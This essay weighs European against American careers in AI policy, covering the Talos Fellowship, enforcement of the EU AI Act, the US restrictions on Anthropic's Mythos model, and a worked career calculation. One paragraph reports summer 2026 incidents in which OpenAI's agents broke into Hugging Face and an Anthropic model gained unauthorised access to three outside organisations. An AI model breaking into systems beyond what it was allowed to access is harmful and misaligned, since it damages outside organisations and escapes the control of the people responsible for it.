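The Talos Fellowship, formerly the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, trains about 50 people a year for careers in European AI policy. Fellows spend eight weeks in a reading group with guest speakers and then a week in Brussels meeting people who work in the field. The strongest fellows then take paid six-month placements, mostly at think tanks. Hosts have included the Centre for European Policy Studies, the OECD's AI policy observatory and FLI. In 2026, Talos planned to add a programme for people with at least ten years' experience.

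Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 fellowship alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Some work at the AI Office. Talos puts the cost of one more six-month placement at €20,000, which excludes most of the organisation's costs. Its projected budget for 2026 was €2.5 million, or around €50,000 per fellow, though some of that money was for the new senior programme.

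Talos also cites a 2025 survey in which 80,000 Hours asked how people could prepare for jobs in AI safety. Talos came second, behind the BlueDot courses, in a list of programmes that respondents had mentioned several times. That is a good sign of its reputation among employers, but Talos overstates the result when it says the survey ranked it the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world. The list covered AI safety in general and didn't measure how many people were hired.

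The 70% figure doesn't measure the fellowship's effect either. Talos selects people with "incredible potential" who already want to work in AI policy, and many of them would have found such jobs without it. If half of the 83 would have, the fellowship added about 17 people to the field, not 58. If 65% would have, it added about four. Talos reports no comparison group, so nobody can tell which guess is closer. It could follow up the applicants it narrowly rejected and see how many found similar work.

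A reader of Talos's fundraising post also asked whether its fellows do more to reduce existential risk from AI than the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. As with Commission jobs, the gain probably depends on the runner-up, so it is likely to be smaller at a think tank that specialises in AI risk than at a general think tank or a ministry. Talos has a stronger case for the placements themselves. When it pays for one, the host may gain a researcher it would not otherwise have hired, in which case there is no runner-up.

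### The worry about American money

Most of Talos's budget has come from one American funder, Coefficient Giving. Talos says this is a problem because some European governments and think tanks hesitate to accept staff whose pay comes entirely from a single US donor, and some have rules against it. It therefore sought €200,000 from other donors to use only for placements in European government institutions. It said early evidence suggested the source of funding mattered, though not for every role.

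This response is sensible but small. The €200,000 would be 8% of the 2026 budget, and Talos expected earlier donors to provide about 80%. An earlier appeal, Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, raised nothing on the funding site Manifund. FLI's page *Talos Network* (2026) lists a grant of $129,000, published in July 2026. The grant gives Talos another donor but does little to make its funding more European, because FLI is also American. FLI also hosts Talos fellows.

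FLI's donors have also attracted attention, and the Politico report said that its ties to Elon Musk and to effective altruism could make some politicians wary. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2023 that talk of existential risk suited the big AI companies, because it gave them access to politicians and drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. FLI has tried to avoid a split between existential risk and present harms by working with digital-rights groups, and in 2021 it backed their joint statement on the Act.

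### Inside or outside

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, argues that one more person often does more good in the civil service than in outside advocacy, mainly because so few people with its writers' priorities work inside. The writers know the Commission well, but they compare it with advocacy only in general terms and give no examples of what advocates achieved.

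Talos has placed people mainly in think tanks. It says it is "unclear" whether government placements do more good than think tank ones, but finds it plausible that they do. In the same post, it calls government placements "arguably the most counterfactually valuable placements available". Talos was asking for money to fund such placements, but the description suggests that it leans the same way as the Commission staff.

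The case for working at a think tank or advocacy group was probably stronger while legislators were still writing the AI Act, because outsiders could propose wording and find a government or a member of the Parliament to support it. Now that the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for AI models, much of the important work involves confidential documents and access to models, which outsiders don't have. This favours working at the AI Office, at least for EU citizens who can test models or build a legal case. Outsiders are still better placed to campaign for the Office's budget, criticise weak enforcement and oppose further cuts to the law.

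Few people will be able to choose freely between the AI Office and an outside job, since the Office has only a few dozen openings at a time. An outside job can lead to one at the Office, as it did for some Talos alumni. People also move the other way. Schyns reports that three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had previously worked for public bodies. For someone who can't get into the AI Office or another relevant unit, a think tank that works on advanced AI is probably a better choice than the first Commission job that comes up, since few Commission jobs carry much influence.

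## The case for putting the United States first, and how much EU law matters

The case for Washington rests mainly on where the leading AI companies are. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* expects the federal government to be "the most consequential regulator of AI in the world", since it has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, while the US government can also regulate a company's research, its exports and the chips it trains on.

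Another reason to put the United States first is that its government can act quickly. 80,000 Hours' guide *The US AI policy landscape* notes that a president can sometimes make sweeping changes overnight, and that the White House could respond to an AI crisis within hours. 80,000 Hours also argues that junior staff can make a big difference, because politicians defer to people who know the subject. But the Commission staff say much the same about Brussels, so this is a reason to work in government in either city.

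The 80,000 Hours job board lists the EU's AI Office among places whose roles could be especially promising for making artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work) go well. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges that most US federal jobs require US citizenship. Its claim about which government matters most doesn't settle where a particular European would do the most good.

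### The arguments collected in 2022

The EA Forum post *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* (2022) lists the arguments on both sides. Its author thought the EU was relevant but tried to strengthen the opposing arguments, and did not weigh the two sides against each other.

The post's first argument for the EU is the Brussels effect. Early precedent matters too, because once a law defines a term such as "robustness", industry may use that definition for 15 to 30 years. Personal fit also favours Brussels for EU citizens, who would struggle to reach influential positions in Washington. Finally, the post counted only about five people from effective altruism working full-time on EU AI governance.

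Only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, and none of those was among the best funded. The EU also has almost no influence over military and intelligence projects, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for those purposes. Another worry was that EU rules would slow American developers more than Chinese ones, because the Americans earn more in Europe. Slowing them would matter most if AGI turns out to be easy to control, since the main question would then be who builds it first.

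The post also reasonably warned that EU law might come too late if AGI arrived within about five years. The AI Act took more than five years to get from proposal to enforceable rules for AI models, so a new law on the same schedule would arrive in the early 2030s. But the rules for models now exist, and the Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk without new legislation. Someone who expects AGI soon therefore has more reason to work on enforcing the current law than on drafting the next one.

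One commenter expected governments to fall back on national power in a crisis and doubted that the EU could act quickly and decisively. The author agreed that this would matter if a government had to step in within three to six months. Over longer periods, the author saw less of an American advantage because Congress was deadlocked, and hoped that an agency with the power to inspect AI would already exist by then. The AI Office is roughly that agency, but it has had its powers for four months, and the author imagined an agency with more than 20 years of experience.

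The same commenter thought that people much better placed for EU work than for the alternatives should do it, but didn't know how large that advantage had to be.

### Whether developers change what they do

Most of the leading developers signed the Code of Practice, with Meta the main exception. The law firm CMS explains in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that a signatory must finish a full assessment of a model's systemic risks two weeks before putting it on the EU market, and may release it there only if the risk is acceptable. The Code also affects how a company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment that requires developers to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. They must also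 give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

If companies do all this, the effects should spread beyond Europe even if no other government copies the law. A developer that finds and fixes a dangerous flaw before a European release will probably fix it for American customers too. But signing the Code doesn't show that a company has done anything new, and several of these developers had safety policies before the Code existed.

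AI providers' compliance record before enforcement began was not encouraging. In March 2026, an AI Office official said the larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the summary of training data that the Act already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). By late August, many had supplied only sketchy summaries or none, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports. The duty had applied for a year by then, but the Commission had only just gained the power to punish providers for ignoring it.

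In its first formal requests that month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv notes that companies must answer. If one doesn't, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

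The AI Office faced a harder case after two incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A Commission spokesman had already said in September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

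There is no public record of a fine or a recall so far. The procedure for fines was still in draft in October. Under that draft, each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). That would help officials build a careful case, but a fine could arrive years after the conduct it punishes. The AI Office can clearly make developers answer questions, but it is too early to say whether it can make them train or release models differently.

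Evidence that other governments copy the EU is weaker still. California's law on frontier AI, like the AI Act, requires large developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Both laws identify the most capable models mainly by the computing power used in training. CMS calls the provisions similar in nature, but Californian legislators could have drawn on the same research and company policies as the EU rather than copying it. The maximum penalty in California is also $1 million per violation, while the EU's is 3% of turnover, which is far more for any large developer.

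### Anthropic's Mythos and models outside the EU market

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it that month in a simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed 22 of 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and was the only model to have finished the whole attack. CMS, relying on reporting by Politico, says the EU was largely left out of the early discussions.

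In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined to attend a hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Anthropic then offered ENISA access, but the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. The delay therefore wasn't simply a matter of Anthropic refusing.

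In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5, three days after Fable's public release, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own employees abroad, and the company switched both off worldwide. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, such as Cisco, kept a preview version, but ENISA was cut off. The Commission could only warn that the controls "should not be discriminatory", in the words of a Euronews headline (2026).

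Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced the first version. The agency may use it only for defensive purposes and doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. There is no public sign that the AI Office has tested any version.

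This episode supports the US-first view more than anything else that has happened since 2022. One order from Washington took a model offline everywhere, while European officials spent months negotiating for access to it. The British example also weakens the case for Brussels, because the UK institute got early access without a law like the AI Act. Technical expertise and good relations with developers seem to have mattered more than legal powers.

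Still, for most of those months the Commission had no enforcement powers. ENISA also got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers helped in either case. It is working with ENISA on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026, which should remove one cause of delay.

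The legal question is harder. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its developer blocks in the EU but someone uses to attack European systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that a developer could also rely on the exemption for testing before release, so the Act may not cover the summer's incidents either. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has arguably left the laboratory, but lawyers disagree, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

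The choice of where to work depends a lot on which AI models pose the main risk. If it comes from models on sale to the public, the AI Office has authority over nearly all the companies that matter. If it comes from models that companies use only internally, for example to develop more powerful AI, the Office's authority is doubtful and the US government's is much stronger.

### Whether the rules last

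The AI Act's model rules have survived one serious attempt to loosen the law. The Digital Omnibus delayed and narrowed other parts of the Act in 2026 but did not change the main duties or the timetable for models. Pressure continues, partly because the US increasingly treats European technology rules as a trade dispute. Governments can also weaken a law without amending it, by discouraging officials from using it. Civil society groups seem to fear this, since Uuk reports that they were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

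American policy has changed faster than EU policy. The Trump administration repealed the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, and the June restrictions on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks. A European regulation is much harder to undo because any change has to go through the full legislative process. Someone who helps establish a good testing practice at the AI Office can therefore be more confident that it will still exist in five years, though the practice may have less effect in the meantime.

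### How open the US route is

80,000 Hours says that most federal jobs require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Some congressional jobs are open to permanent residents, but permanent residents have an even harder time getting them. Many think tanks hire foreigners, and 80,000 Hours considers a junior think tank job good preparation for government. However, a European without US citizenship may never be able to move from a think tank into a government job.

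US citizens face obstacles too. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and a past donation can tie a person to one party. Political appointees usually leave when a new administration takes office. Career civil servants stay, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service post because promotion is slow. Many jobs also require a security clearance, which can take more than a year and may be harder to get for people with concerning foreign ties. Dual citizens may want to check early whether this affects them.

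80,000 Hours also acknowledges that working in the US government carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. A staffer might tie AI safety to one party, giving the other a reason to reject it, or help pass a weak measure that makes people think the problem is under control. The same could happen in Brussels, but a mistake in Washington would affect the leading developers more directly.

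State governments are easier to enter. They move faster than the federal government and attract fewer applicants, and a state such as California is large enough for its laws to matter nationally. However, Congress could override state laws.

Federal officials now have a say over models before release, which makes some of their jobs more valuable. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the government also used export controls against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the resulting system as licensing in practice.

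The Commission has nothing as quick as the US testing framework, but its powers are set out in public. The US administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A newcomer can hardly plan a career around an arrangement whose staff and rules are secret, and the next president could abandon it. But for someone already in the right office, working on it may be the most important job in AI policy.

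### A worked comparison

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an EU citizen has a 10% chance of getting a post at the AI Office and a 1% chance of getting a comparable one in the US government. If an unsuccessful attempt is worth nothing, the value of each path is the chance of getting the post multiplied by the good the person would do in it. The US path is then better only if the person would do more than ten times as much good in the American post.

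A dual citizen might have a 5% chance in the US, and the answer changes:

| Person (illustrative) | Chance of an AI Office post | Chance of a US post | The US is better if its post matters more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU citizen | 10% | 1% | 10 times as much |
| Dual citizen | 10% | 5% | 2 times as much |
| Dual citizen with experience in Washington | 10% | 10% | The same amount |

This gives a rough answer to the 2022 commenter's question, which is that Brussels makes sense only if a person's advantage there is at least as large as the advantage of the American post. Given what happened with Mythos, a good US post could easily matter twice as much. Someone who thinks secret models inside American companies are the main danger might say ten times, but that is a lot to assume about a single junior job.

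The calculation leaves out what happens to people who don't get the post, and that can change the result completely. If the AI Office post is worth 1 and people who miss out in either city find think tank work worth 0.2, the EU path is worth 0.28 (0.1 for the chance of the post and 0.18 for the fallback). The US post then has to matter only about 8 times as much as the AI Office post for the two paths to be equal. If the fallback in Washington is worth 0.3, the US path is better even if the government post is worth nothing. If it is worth only 0.1, perhaps because of visa problems, the US post has to matter about 18 times as much.

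If someone has a 1% chance of getting their ideal job, their choice of career should depend mostly on what they would do in the other 99% of cases. A European drawn to Washington should therefore find out which jobs in the city are open to foreigners, and how much good those jobs would do, before considering how powerful the White House is.
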